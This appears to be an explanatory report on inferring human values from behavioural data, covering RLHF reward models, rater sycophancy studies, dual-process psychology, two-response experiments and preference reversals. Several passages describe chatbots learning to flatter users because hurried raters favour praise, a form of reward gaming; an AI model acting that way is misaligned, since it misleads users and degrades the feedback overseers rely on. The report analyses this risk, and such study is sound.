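# Telling snap reactions from reflectively endorsed criteria when inferring human values

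## What are snap reactions and endorsed criteria, and why must a learner tell them apart?

Value inference means estimating what a person values from what they do, choose, rate or say. A video site uses viewing time, a shop uses purchases, and a chatbot company uses ratings from users and paid raters. These are all behavioural data, or records of what people did. The approach comes from the economists' idea of revealed preference, which holds that an observer can infer people's preferences from their choices without asking them.

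Few researchers assume that people choose perfectly. The most common assumption, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, is "Boltzmann rationality", on which people choose better options more often but not always:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability that a person picks option c, E[U(c)] is the value they expect from it, and β measures how reliably they pick the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. To infer a person's values, the learner takes many of their choices and looks for the values U that would make those choices most probable.

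Chatbot developers use a version of this called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model writes two answers to the same prompt and a rater marks the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict such marks, and adjust the chatbot until its answers get high scores from the reward model. They collect comparisons because, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, it is much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Some interfaces let raters grade how strongly they prefer an answer, but training usually keeps only which one won. The standard formula, due to the statisticians Bradley and Terry, is the Boltzmann rule applied to two options:

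P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

where r is the score that the reward model gives an answer. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists what ends up in that one number: helpfulness, honesty, tone and length, but also the rater's psychology and whatever the interface nudged them towards.

### A rater and two answers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Since the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, what other structures are?" One answer compliments the question and confidently lists some dams and highways. The other says flatly that neither the Wall nor anything else people have built is visible from the Moon. A rater picks the first answer in five seconds. They would have picked the second if they had spent a few minutes checking, but the dataset records only that they picked the first.

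Raters do lean towards flattering answers, a fault usually called sycophancy, though less than its reputation suggests. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an automated grader to score how far answers in three human-preference datasets validated the user. They measured the gap between how often the preferred answer was the more validating one and how often it was the less validating one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and ties were the most common result in all three. Where the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between models, and slightly negative in Community Alignment, a dataset built to study diverse values.

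Experiments with live chatbots are mixed too. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried three assistants, and 54.6% wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. But participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), if anything, disliked a chatbot that the researchers had made more sycophantic than the ordinary version.

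Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, suggest how these results might fit together. Their unmodified chatbot already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark, and making it more sycophantic did not improve its ratings. People rated the version that put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying, although it held on to correct answers far better under pressure. So the rater's five-second pick is plausible, though it isn't what most raters do most of the time. The claim that the rater would switch after checking is an assumption here, and none of these ratings establishes it.

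### The verdict and the standard behind it

The five-second pick is a *snap reaction*, an evaluation made quickly and with little effort, before considering reasons for and against it. The pick after checking is a *considered judgement*, a verdict on a particular case that a person reaches after taking time, getting relevant information and comparing it with their other verdicts. An *endorsed criterion* is a general standard that a person, on reflection, thinks should be used to judge cases of a certain kind. The rater's criterion might be that an answer that corrects a false premise is better than one that builds on it.

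The chatbot will mostly face prompts that no rater has seen, so it matters whether it learns a rater's verdict on one pair of answers or the standard behind it, which carries over to other pairs. Raters with different standards can reach the same verdict. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. These raters could agree on one pair and disagree on the next. Instructions also affect verdicts, since a rater told to mark the less harmful answer is applying someone else's norm and may well prefer the other answer all things considered. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that applied alignment work conflates judgments made under such a norm with all-things-considered preferences.

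People also break standards they hold. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) gives an unusually clear example from baseball. The rulebook defines the strike zone as a rectangle, but umpires actually call an irregular oval that is shorter and wider, so a machine trained on their calls would learn the oval.

Most standards are unwritten, and people can only partly describe their own. Psychologists have long estimated how much weight a judge gives each cue from a series of the judge's verdicts, then compared those weights with the ones the judge reports. According to *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), which applies this method to AI answers, judges have real but partial insight into their own weights. A mismatch is hard to interpret because the judge may lack insight, judge inconsistently, or be thinking of qualities that the analyst did not measure. Naveed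 and Fain cite an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they want from AI. This seems to conflict with the low marks their accurate chatbot received, but a survey answer can also be a snap reaction.

### Fast, automatic and unendorsed

This report uses System 1 and System 2, the popular labels for fast, automatic thinking and slow, effortful thinking, as shorthand. The labels don't indicate which verdict a person endorses. The psychologist Keith Stanovich introduced them in 1999 as neutral names for two lists of properties that other theorists had proposed. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013), he and Jonathan Evans object that the labels suggest exactly two systems in the brain, and they go back to speaking of Type 1 and Type 2 processes. They define Type 2 processing as the kind that needs working memory and lets people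 reason about hypotheticals. It also tends to be slow, but that isn't part of the definition.

Three properties are in play, and each can occur without the others.

A fast judgment can still be deliberate. Evans and Stanovich allow that people can do Type 2 thinking in a "quick and casual" way. For example, a rater told to prefer the shorter of two correct answers might deliberately apply that rule in three seconds.

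Automatic behaviour need not be fast. In *Automaticity*, a review of the research, Moors (2016) gives the everyday example of eating the bowl of nuts in front of one, which can take half an hour. Her examples also include pulling one's hand off a hot stove, which is automatic and fast, yet practically anyone would endorse it on reflection. A response can also be unendorsed without being fast or automatic, as when someone spends an evening drafting a cutting email, weighing every word, and wishes by morning that they had never sent it.

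The word "automatic" covers several properties. Moors separates being uncontrolled, unconscious, undemanding of attention and fast, and advises authors to say which they mean, because a response can be automatic in one sense but not in another. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. "Ten cents" springs to mind as the price of the ball, though the answer is five. The essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* relays an observation by the psychologists Melnikoff and Bargh that people cannot stop that first answer from coming, yet it comes only if they mean to solve the puzzle, so it is both uncontrollable and intentional.

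A learner would be wrong to throw out every quick rating. An astronomer rating the Moon question would pick the correction in two seconds and stand by it. Kleinberg and colleagues, who worry more than most about automatic behaviour, say it is usually very valuable and can work better than deliberation in predictable settings where people have had practice.

### What else could explain the click

Suppose the rater's pick does differ from their considered judgement. A snap reaction is only one of the possible reasons.

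The rater's finger may have slipped. The Boltzmann rule allows for this kind of noise, and enough data will average it out. Suppose that by the rater's considered standards the plain answer deserves a score of 1 and the flattering one 0. The Bradley–Terry formula then has the plain answer winning 73% of the time. More noise moves that figure towards 50% but never below it, so the better answer still wins more often over many ratings. Now suppose that praise adds 2 points to an answer whenever people judge in a hurry. The gap between plain and flattering becomes 1 − 2 = −1, and the plain answer wins only 27% of the time. More hurried ratings will just make the learner surer that flattery is better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise this objection to noise models in general, arguing that human departures from the best choice are often systematic and that a term for random error does not cover them.

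The rater may instead have believed that the Wall is visible from the Moon, in which case the problem was missing information. One way to separate this from a snap reaction is to tell the rater the fact and keep the five-second limit. If the rater switches answers, the first choice came from not knowing the fact. If the rater still picks the answer with the compliment, the rater is reacting to the tone. The example mixes the two causes because checking both takes time and supplies a fact. Many real reversals are probably mixed in the same way.

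A real change of mind is different from a lapse. After a year of being misled by charming chatbots, the rater might come to care more about accuracy. The old pick would not have been a lapse, because it fit the standard the rater held at the time. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran into the problem of telling the two apart when they asked more than 400 people, over three to five sessions, which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Every session included the same six pairs, and on average people changed their answer to a repeated pair 6–20% of the time. Some participants seemed to have simplified how they decided, while others seemed merely erratic. A learner should follow a change that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from fatigue, but it is hard to tell which is which from the choices alone.

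A person may also answer only because someone asked, without having an opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues call such an answer a "non-attitude", a term from survey research. Non-attitudes are unlikely for the Moon question but quite likely when people choose between two versions of "Hello, how can I help?"

### The inversion problem

Kleinberg and colleagues call the general difficulty an *inversion problem*. It arises when an algorithm predicts behaviour but the people who built or use it want to know a mental state, such as a preference or an expert opinion, that the data do not contain. They compare it to sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long sound takes to come back, and converting those times into distances requires a physical model of how sound travels in water. Inferring mental states from behavioural data likewise requires a psychological model. That requirement is easy to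 overlook because clicks and ratings, unlike sonar pings, look as though anyone could read them directly.

Their main illustration is an imaginary "smart pantry" that tracks what its owner eats and restocks to match, which works well for milk. But the owner cannot resist Doritos, and has kept the habit in check by buying only a few small bags. Because the Doritos always run out, the pantry orders large bags, then more of them. It predicts accurately what the owner will eat, but the owner now eats far more Doritos than they want to. More data would improve the predictions without fixing this. Kleinberg and colleagues add that there would be no problem if the goal were to get people to eat more. A learner has to tell snap reactions from considered ones only when its purpose is to serve the considered ones.

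The other case is a tired radiologist. Developers who want software to read x-rays usually train it on radiologists' diagnoses, because data on each patient's actual condition is rarely available. Yet radiologists' errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the start. The developers want the software to learn the radiologists' expertise, but the diagnoses also reflect their fatigue. Kleinberg and colleagues knew of no medical algorithm that corrected for this, and the training data typically did not record how long the doctor had been working.

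The fracture diagnosis can in principle be checked, because the patient either has the fracture or does not. No test can show how many Doritos the owner really wants. The rater's case is in between, since the claim about the Moon can be checked, but how much warmth should count for in an answer cannot.

The gap between snap reactions and endorsed criteria also does more harm when developers train a chatbot on such data than when they only use the data to make forecasts. Evans and Stanovich call an environment "hostile" to Type 1 processing when others know which simple cues trigger it and arrange those cues to their own advantage, as advertisers do. A chatbot tuned for high scores from a reward model that was itself trained on hurried picks can create such an environment without anyone planning it, for example by learning to praise users if raters tend to pick responses that contain praise.

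One candidate for what the learner should infer is "preferences" as Kleinberg and colleagues define them in a footnote: "what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously". They concede in the same footnote that nobody can hope to measure *true* preferences, and they question what measuring them would even mean. They still think the project is worthwhile, because a partial inversion from behavior to preferences can help. A pantry that treated the Doritos as ambiguous evidence and the vegetables as fairly good evidence would already be an improvement. But the concession limits what anyone can claim. Developers can give the rater ten minutes and a search engine and record the second pick. That shows what this person chooses under those conditions, but someone still has to argue that those were the right conditions.

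## What do experiments show about first and second judgements?

Since 2011 psychologists have run experiments similar to letting a rater judge twice. They make people answer a question at once, then ask it again and let them take as long as they like. In most of these experiments few people change their answers, which suggests that snap reactions and considered judgements usually agree. What a learner can conclude from this depends on how well the experimenters prevented people from thinking the first time and how much people thought the second time.

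### Override or competition

Dual-process theorists have proposed two main accounts of how fast, intuitive processing and slow, deliberate processing might interact. On the *serial* account, people default to the fast response and deliberate only if they notice something wrong with it, in which case they may override it. On the *parallel* account, people start both kinds of processing at once, and the two compete whenever they lead to different answers. In the Great Wall example, the rater on the serial account likes the compliment first and may then notice the false premise. On the parallel account, the rater starts checking the premise immediately, but the compliment takes effect sooner.

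De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, argues that neither account works as it stands. On one, people would have to deliberate to find out whether they need to, because they can't notice that a gut answer conflicts with the reasoned one until they have both. The parallel account avoids this circularity, but on it people waste effort whenever the two processes agree. They also can't trust a fast answer until the slow one arrives, so they lose the benefit of speed. De Neys blames both problems on *exclusivity*, his term for the assumption that when the two processes conflict, one answer comes from intuition and people can reach the other only by deliberating.

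If exclusivity held, a rater's quick picks in such cases would contain no trace of the standard the rater would apply after thinking, so collecting more quick picks would not help infer that standard. Exclusivity also implies that anyone who ends up with the deliberate answer should have started with the intuitive one, which experimenters can check.

### How to force a fast answer

Researchers usually elicit first judgements by setting a deadline, which has to leave enough time to read the question but not to think about it. In *Intuition Rather Than Deliberation Determines Selfish and Prosocial Choices*, Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys (2021) set the limit for one of their experiments on sharing money by timing six people as they read the problems and clicked on an answer at random. These people took 3.4 seconds on average, so the researchers set the limit at four. But people read at different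 speeds, so a fast reader may have a second or two left to think, while a slow one may have to answer before finishing the question.

Experimenters can also keep people's working memory busy. Before each choice, Bago and colleagues showed people a three-by-three grid with crosses in four of the squares, and afterwards asked them to pick out the pattern from four options. People could neglect the grid and think about the question instead, so the researchers discarded every trial with a wrong pattern. A harder problem is that memory load may change answers for reasons unrelated to deliberation. The lecture notes *Conflicting Evidence against a Dual-Process Theory of Moral Judgement* describe experiments by Gawronski and colleagues in which load made people more reluctant to act at all, without making them less sensitive to consequences. If saving more people always requires acting, that reluctance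 is easy to mistake for respect for a moral rule.

Experimenters can instead ask people to go with their gut. This lets response times vary, but it relies on people following the instruction. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, told one group to choose between stocks spontaneously and as quickly as possible. That group still took 5.6 seconds per choice, longer than the four seconds that Bago and colleagues allowed in that experiment, though the stock problems had more to read. The wording of the instruction can also hint at an answer. Some experimenters have told people to use emotion rather than reason, which may suggest what sort of verdict the experimenters hope to hear.

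None of these methods can prove that people did no deliberating. De Neys acknowledges this and points out that dual-process theory doesn't specify how many seconds pass before intuition ends and deliberation begins. The best evidence that people deliberated little is that shorter deadlines and heavier cognitive loads typically left the results unchanged. A defender of exclusivity could still reply that the constraints were never tight enough.

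### Answering the same question twice

In a two-response experiment, each person answers the same question twice, so researchers can see who switched. *The Intuitive Greater Good* (Bago and De Neys, 2019) reports four such studies on sacrificial dilemmas, in which people decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several. People gave their first answer against a deadline while holding other information in memory. They then saw the dilemma again and gave a final answer with neither constraint.

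Bago and De Neys tested the theory that people who end up approving the sacrifice first recoil from it, then reason their way past the recoil. Some participants did this, but Bago and De Neys report that such corrections "were the exception rather than the rule". In the vast majority of cases where the final answer approved the sacrifice, the first answer had too. De Neys (2020), in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, concludes that these people had no contrary intuition to override, because "their initial hunch is already utilitarian in nature".

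The money experiments used the same design, and the first of them shows how large the shares can be. Bago and colleagues had 112 Hungarian students divide 100 points between themselves and a stranger. In a typical trial a student could keep 61 points or keep 51. After the researchers dropped the 9.6% of trials with a missed deadline or a wrong pattern, the results were:

| First choice | Final choice | Share of trials |
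|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | 42.8% |
| Fairer | Fairer | 39.6% |
| Selfish | Fairer | 8.8% |
| Fairer | Selfish | 7.6% |

About 85% of the final selfish choices and 82% of the final fair ones were the same as the student's first choice. Six further studies, including games about cooperating and about punishing selfish players, showed the same general pattern.

The two kinds of switch nearly cancelled out. Students chose selfishly 51.6% of the time at first and 50.4% of the time at the end. A learner could therefore use the quick answers to estimate the group average with almost no error, but if it used them to infer each student's final choice, it would be wrong about one time in six.

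Some students may have repeated their first choice just to look consistent. To check for this, Bago and colleagues had 82 other students make the same choices once, with no time limit. These students chose selfishly 43.4% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 50.4% in the main study. But comparing totals can't rule out the problem, because a wish to look consistent could have suppressed switches in both directions equally and left the totals almost unchanged. The true rate of switching could therefore be higher than the table suggests.

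A bigger worry is that students decided quickly even when they had plenty of time. The 82 with no time limit spent about 2.5 seconds on each choice, compared with 2.0 for those who had a deadline and a grid to memorise. Each point was worth about one US cent, so the fairer split cost a student ten to thirty cents, which may not have called for much thought. No student received new information between the two answers. The final choices were less hurried than the first, but still much less considered than the conclusions a person might reach after checking facts and comparing cases.

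The pattern is similar for puzzles with a right answer. Bago and De Neys ran four two-response experiments on reasoning problems for *Fast logic?* (2017). De Neys reports that across studies of this kind, people who finish with the correct answer have often given it at the start. This holds even for the bat-and-ball problem, where "ten cents" is supposed to be the wrong answer that everyone has to overcome. He also cites a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll, who limited deliberation on a wide range of classic problems and found that accuracy fell from 62% to 52%. Deliberation evidently helped, but people who could hardly deliberate still got about half of the answers right.

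Even people who never arrive at the "deliberate" answer seem to register it. De Neys gives the example of two trays of marbles, where drawing a red one wins a prize. The small tray has one red marble out of ten, and the large tray has nine out of a hundred. The small tray offers better odds, but many people prefer the large one because it has more red marbles. If the large tray has eleven red marbles instead, it has both more red marbles and better odds, so there is no conflict. People who choose the large tray in both versions generally take longer and feel less confident when the small tray has the better odds, although a few studies have failed to find this. Białek and De Neys, in *Dual processes and moral conflict* (2017), found a similar sensitivity in moral dilemmas. People who refused to sacrifice one person still sensed that their choice conflicted with saving more lives, even under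 memory load.

A first response, then, often already reflects the consideration that a person would rely on after thinking, so a learner that discarded all quick responses would lose much of the information it needs about that person's values. But these experiments compare verdicts, and someone can give the same verdict twice for different reasons, or for no particular reason. Matching verdicts therefore don't show that the person held the principle from the start, and moral psychologists have had great trouble establishing that.

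### Duty, outcomes and speed

Much of that trouble concerns a theory psychologist Joshua Greene has developed since 2001. In the standard trolley dilemma, a runaway train will kill five workmen unless you pull a lever that diverts it towards one. In the footbridge version, you can stop it only by pushing a large man onto the track. Both actions sacrifice one person to save five, but people are much less willing to push the man than to pull the lever. Greene proposed that automatic emotional responses favour *deontological* verdicts, which treat some acts as wrong whatever they achieve, and that controlled reasoning favours *utilitarian* verdicts, which weigh outcomes.

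If this were right, a learner could treat refusals to push as probable snap reactions and approvals as probable products of thought, without measuring anything else about the person. Early evidence seemed to support this view. People who approved of pushing took longer to answer, people with more working memory tended to give more utilitarian verdicts, and some experimenters found that time pressure or memory load made such verdicts rarer.

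Later experiments gave conflicting results. According to *Conflicting Evidence*, Tinghög and colleagues found no effect of time pressure or cognitive load, while Rosas and Aguilar-Pardo found that extreme time pressure produced more utilitarian answers. Vega and colleagues used the same method in two studies and linked fast answers to deontological verdicts in the first and utilitarian ones in the second. Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, had 119 Japanese students judge the standard trolley case and found that utilitarian verdicts fell from 52.9% under time pressure to 43.7% with time to deliberate. In three experiments that Kara-Yakoubian (2025) describes in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms but not to consequences.

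Greene's side also has evidence from eight studies, reported by Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020) in *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*, that link utilitarian verdicts to a tendency to reason. Capraro, Everett and Earp (2019) found that urging people to rely on intuition made them less willing to harm one person for the sake of others, but did not reduce their concern for the welfare of strangers. Utilitarianism involves both that willingness and that concern, so the finding is a problem for simply equating utilitarian thinking with slow thinking.

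One explanation for the mixed results is that early experimenters used dilemmas in which the utilitarian answer happened to be unpopular. For *On the Wrong Track* (2012), researchers asked 18 people for their unreflective verdicts and counted a verdict as intuitive if at least 13 of them gave it. They also included cases where following a rule is the counterintuitive choice, such as refusing to tell a lie that would prevent harm. When other people judged the dilemmas in a brain scanner, differences in behaviour and brain activity varied with how intuitive a verdict was, and hardly at all with whether it was utilitarian or deontological.

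Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, go further and argue that researchers cannot infer a person's reasoning from the verdict at all. Researchers could do so only by assuming that people use only these two kinds of reasoning, that each kind always leads to the same choice, and that nobody makes mistakes. If half of the participants pull the lever, the usual interpretation is that half are utilitarians, but all of them may have answered at random, or all may be utilitarians who get it wrong half the time. Quinlan and Cohen add that the brain scans in Greene's original study showed differences between kinds of dilemma, not between people who approved and people who refused.

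The same objection applies to some of the evidence against Greene. A participant who approves the sacrifice twice may not have counted lives either time. The two-response experiments are therefore good evidence that people keep many of their verdicts when they reconsider, but weaker evidence of which principle led to those verdicts. Raters who agree on "helpful" for different reasons present the same problem, and asking the same question again does not solve it.

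Greene has since accepted that neither kind of verdict is reliably faster, but still holds that different brain systems produce them. For example, patients with damage to a part of the prefrontal cortex involved in emotion approve of sacrificing one person to save several far more often than other people do. He may well be right, but a learner still could not tell from a log of quick ratings which system produced them.

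### Are people generous in a hurry?

The most thorough test of a time-pressure effect concerned cooperation. Rand, Greene and Nowak reported in 2012 that people are more generous when they have to decide fast. In one experiment, strangers in groups of four each chose how much money to put into a common project. Some had to decide within ten seconds, and others had to wait at least that long. Those under pressure contributed 8.6 percentage points more. In the original article, the researchers counted only people who had kept to the time limits, which widened the gap to 15.31 points.

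*Registered replication report* (Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2017) combined 21 new runs of the experiment, all with plans registered in advance. People under time pressure contributed 0.37 points less when everyone was counted, but 10.37 points more when the analysis included only those who had kept to the time limits. In the time-pressure group, 65.9% of people had missed the deadline, so the two analyses covered very different sets of people.

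Excluding people who miss the deadline can create a ten-point gap even if the deadline changes nobody's mind. Suppose that a third of people are quick deciders who always give 60% of their money, and the rest are slow deciders who always give 45%. Everyone can wait ten seconds, so the group with the forced delay includes both types and gives 50% on average. Only the quick deciders meet the deadline, so once the slow deciders are excluded, the time-pressure group gives 60%. Bouwmeester and colleagues concluded that their results were consistent with this kind of selection and with no causal effect of time pressure.

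Rand (2017), in *Reflections on the Time-Pressure Cooperation Registered Replication Report*, replied that the results were ambiguous. If only a third of people met the deadline, an analysis that counts everyone will dilute any real effect. Rand calculated that the data were compatible with a true effect of up to 5.45 points. The replications had also put a timer on the screen, at Rand's suggestion. People who watched it run out could still answer, and they may have been annoyed, answered at random, or started to deliberate.

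Rand also looked for signs of selection and found none. After he adjusted for traits the laboratories measured, such as trust and experience with similar games, the gap among people who kept to the limits was 11.8 points. This is fair evidence against selection on those traits, but it can't rule out selection on unmeasured ones, and Rand designed the analysis after seeing the results. In a later analysis, which De Neys cites, Rand pooled various ways of limiting deliberation or encouraging intuition and found that they raised generous choices by 3.1% on average, so any increase in generosity from hurry is small.

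Comparisons of quick and slow ratings from a live product have the same selection problem, but worse, because nobody assigned the raters to be quick or slow. The quick ratings may come mostly from experienced users, bored users, or people on their phones. A difference between the two sets could then reflect who was rating rather than how any of them would judge after more thought.

### One kind of thinking or two?

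Some psychologists think the division is a mistake. Melnikoff and Bargh argued in 2018 that researchers learn little from sorting processes into two types, because features such as speed, effort and awareness do not reliably go together. Others favour *single-process* models, in which intuition and deliberation differ in degree. In some of these models, people gather evidence until they have enough to decide, and deliberating means requiring more evidence before stopping.

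Evans and Stanovich had answered similar complaints five years earlier. They agreed that many of the criticisms apply to a number of dual-process theories, and they declined to defend a generic version that nobody in particular holds. They claimed only that there is clear empirical evidence for a distinction between two types of processing in reasoning and decision making. They define Type 2 processing by its use of working memory, so finding that speed and awareness don't always go together does not refute their view. De Neys thinks his own argument holds whether intuition and deliberation differ in kind or only in degree. He argues that it is wrong to assume that one answer can come only from intuition and another only from deliberation.

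Forst and Glöckner directly tested the single-process view. They asked 128 people to choose the better of two stocks 60 times, using predictions from four experts with different track records. They told 67 people to decide intuitively and the other 61 to take their time and reflect. The instructions worked. The reflective group took 9.2 seconds per choice and picked the statistically better stock 91% of the time, compared with 5.6 seconds and 87% for the intuitive group.

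The researchers then tested which model of decision making best explained each person's choices, response times and confidence. In the *coherence* model, a network links the stocks and the experts' predictions, which strengthen or weaken one another until one stock is clearly ahead. The other models were step-by-step rules, such as following the most reliable expert who has a preference, or adding up the predictions weighted by each expert's record. The coherence model was the best fit for 59% of people overall, and the mix of strategies did not differ significantly between the groups. If deliberation were a different kind of thinking, more people in the reflective group should have used the step-by-step rules. People also answered faster when the evidence clearly favoured one stock, whereas someone adding up scores one by one should take about equally long each time, because the amount of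 information never varied.

With only 60-odd people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest shift in strategy. The stock task also has a right answer and shows all the relevant information on one screen. A person deciding how blunt a chatbot should be has neither a right answer to find nor all the relevant information in view, and might need the kind of hypothetical reasoning that Evans and Stanovich describe.

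How people's judgements change when they hurry matters more to a learner than how many mental processes produce those judgements. If hurried people weigh the same considerations in the same proportions but make more slips, more data will average out the errors in their ratings. If hurrying changes the proportions, the ratings are biased, even if a single process produces them all. In the stock experiment, the reflective group appeared to give more weight to differences in the experts' reliability, but this effect was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run.

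## Which judgements do people reverse when they think again?

Most people in a two-response experiment, which asks the same question twice, repeat their first answer. But when the form of the question changes, people often contradict themselves, even if nobody is hurrying them.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets like this one:

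- Safe bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- Long shot: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The safe bet offers a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, so it is worth $3.95 on average. The long shot offers a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, so it is worth $3.94. People often chose the safe bet when asked which they would rather play, but the same people usually asked for more money to sell the long shot. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 people set a higher minimum selling price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet.

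Suppose someone prefers the safe bet but values it at $4 and the long shot at $5. A trader could sell them the long shot for $5, swap it for the safe bet, and buy the safe bet back for $4. The person would end up with no bet and a dollar less, and the trader could repeat the trades.

Economists call this pattern a *preference reversal*, although the people involved have not reconsidered their judgements. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott hoped to discredit the finding, but reported in 1979 that it persisted even with real money at stake and many other precautions in place. They also considered whether people had behaved oddly because the earlier experimenters were psychologists.

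The usual explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the dollar prizes, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. Even if that's right, it doesn't settle which answer a person would keep after thinking it over. They might decide that they had given the $16 too much weight, or that they had picked the safe bet out of timidity. Some of the people Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed kept both answers even after hearing why they conflicted. A learner would infer a preference for the safe bet from the choices alone, but for the $16 bet from the prices alone.

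### Side by side or alone

People can also contradict themselves even when every answer is a price. In 1996, Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered an average of $27 for the bigger one and $19 for the smaller. People who saw only one offered more for the smaller dictionary, with an average of $24, compared with $20 for the bigger.

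Hsee's explanation is that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see it next to 20,000, whereas anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad. A rater comparing two chatbot answers judges them jointly, while a user who clicks a thumbs-up under a single answer judges it separately.

Neither joint nor separate judgements are reliably closer to what people endorse. People have more information when they judge two options together, and for dictionaries the joint judgement seems the better guide, since the point of a dictionary is the entries. But a comparison can also exaggerate a difference that hardly matters. Someone looking at two televisions side by side in a shop may pay extra for a slightly sharper picture that they would never notice at home. Researchers therefore have to show people their conflicting answers and ask which one they endorse.

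### Savage corrects himself

The most famous person to face such a conflict was the statistician Leonard Savage. In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais gave him two hypothetical questions, and Savage's answers broke a rule of his own theory of rational choice. As Dietrich, Staras and Sugden recount in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, he then convinced himself that he had made an error. He did so by imagining the options as a lottery with 100 tickets:

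| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question, safe option | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| First question, risky option | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Second question, safe option | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Second question, risky option | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Like many people, Savage had picked the safe option in the first question and the risky option in the second. But within each question, tickets 12–100 pay the same whichever option one picks, so on his theory they should make no difference. The other eleven tickets are identical in the two questions, so someone who plays safe in one should play safe in the other. Savage changed his second answer and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought there had been no error, because a guaranteed fortune has an appeal that an 11% chance of one lacks.

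Economists call the rule the *independence axiom*, or in Savage's version the sure-thing principle. In 1974 Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether ordinary people would follow the axiom once they heard the case for it. They had 29 people answer Allais's questions, read an argument against the answers they had given, and answer again. The most common pattern the second time was still to break the axiom. In a second experiment, people read arguments for both sides before choosing. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, call the results puzzling because people rated the argument against the axiom as more compelling, yet on Allais's problem most of them chose as the axiom requires.

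An experimenter who gives people arguments may also push them towards one side, and nobody knows whether these pushes cancel out. Later researchers tried to avoid this by using people's own answers as the arguments.

### Endorsing a rule and breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, came closest to observing an endorsed criterion and a choice separately. In the main experiment, 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, first saw some general rules for choosing between lotteries and decided whether to let each rule choose for them or to choose for themselves. They then made lottery choices that the researchers had picked because people often break the rules on them. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and a choice they had made, and could change the choice, drop the rule, do both, or do neither. Their decisions at every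 stage could affect how much money they received.

Nielsen and Rehbeck mixed in reversed rules, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A", to check whether people would accept any rule an experimenter showed them. People accepted the sensible rules about 85% of the time and the reversed ones about 10% of the time. However, they were no better at following the rules they accepted than the ones they declined. They broke accepted rules in 30% of cases and declined ones in 24%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

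What they did about each conflict depended heavily on the rule:

| Rule the person had accepted and then broken | Changed the choice | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the same choice each time (consistency) | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| If A is best of three, choose A when one of the others is gone (irrelevant alternatives) | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| If A beats B and B beats C, choose A over C (transitivity) | 66% | 5% | 17% |
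| Ignore a part that both lotteries share, whatever it is (branch independence) | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Keep the same preference when both lotteries are mixed with a third (independence) | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Take the lottery with better chances at every prize level (dominance) | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six sensible rules (468 conflicts) | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All six reversed rules (124 conflicts) | 20% | 35% | 33% |

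The remaining few per cent did both or made a change that left a conflict. For the sensible rules, people who resolved a conflict usually changed the choice, as Savage did. For the reversed rules, they more often dropped the rule, so they were not just obeying whatever was on the screen.

People left more than a third of the conflicts with sensible rules unresolved, probably partly because they got tired. They left 31% unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last, though that rise could be chance. In another version of the experiment, where people had more conflicts to work through, the share rose from 33% to 65%.

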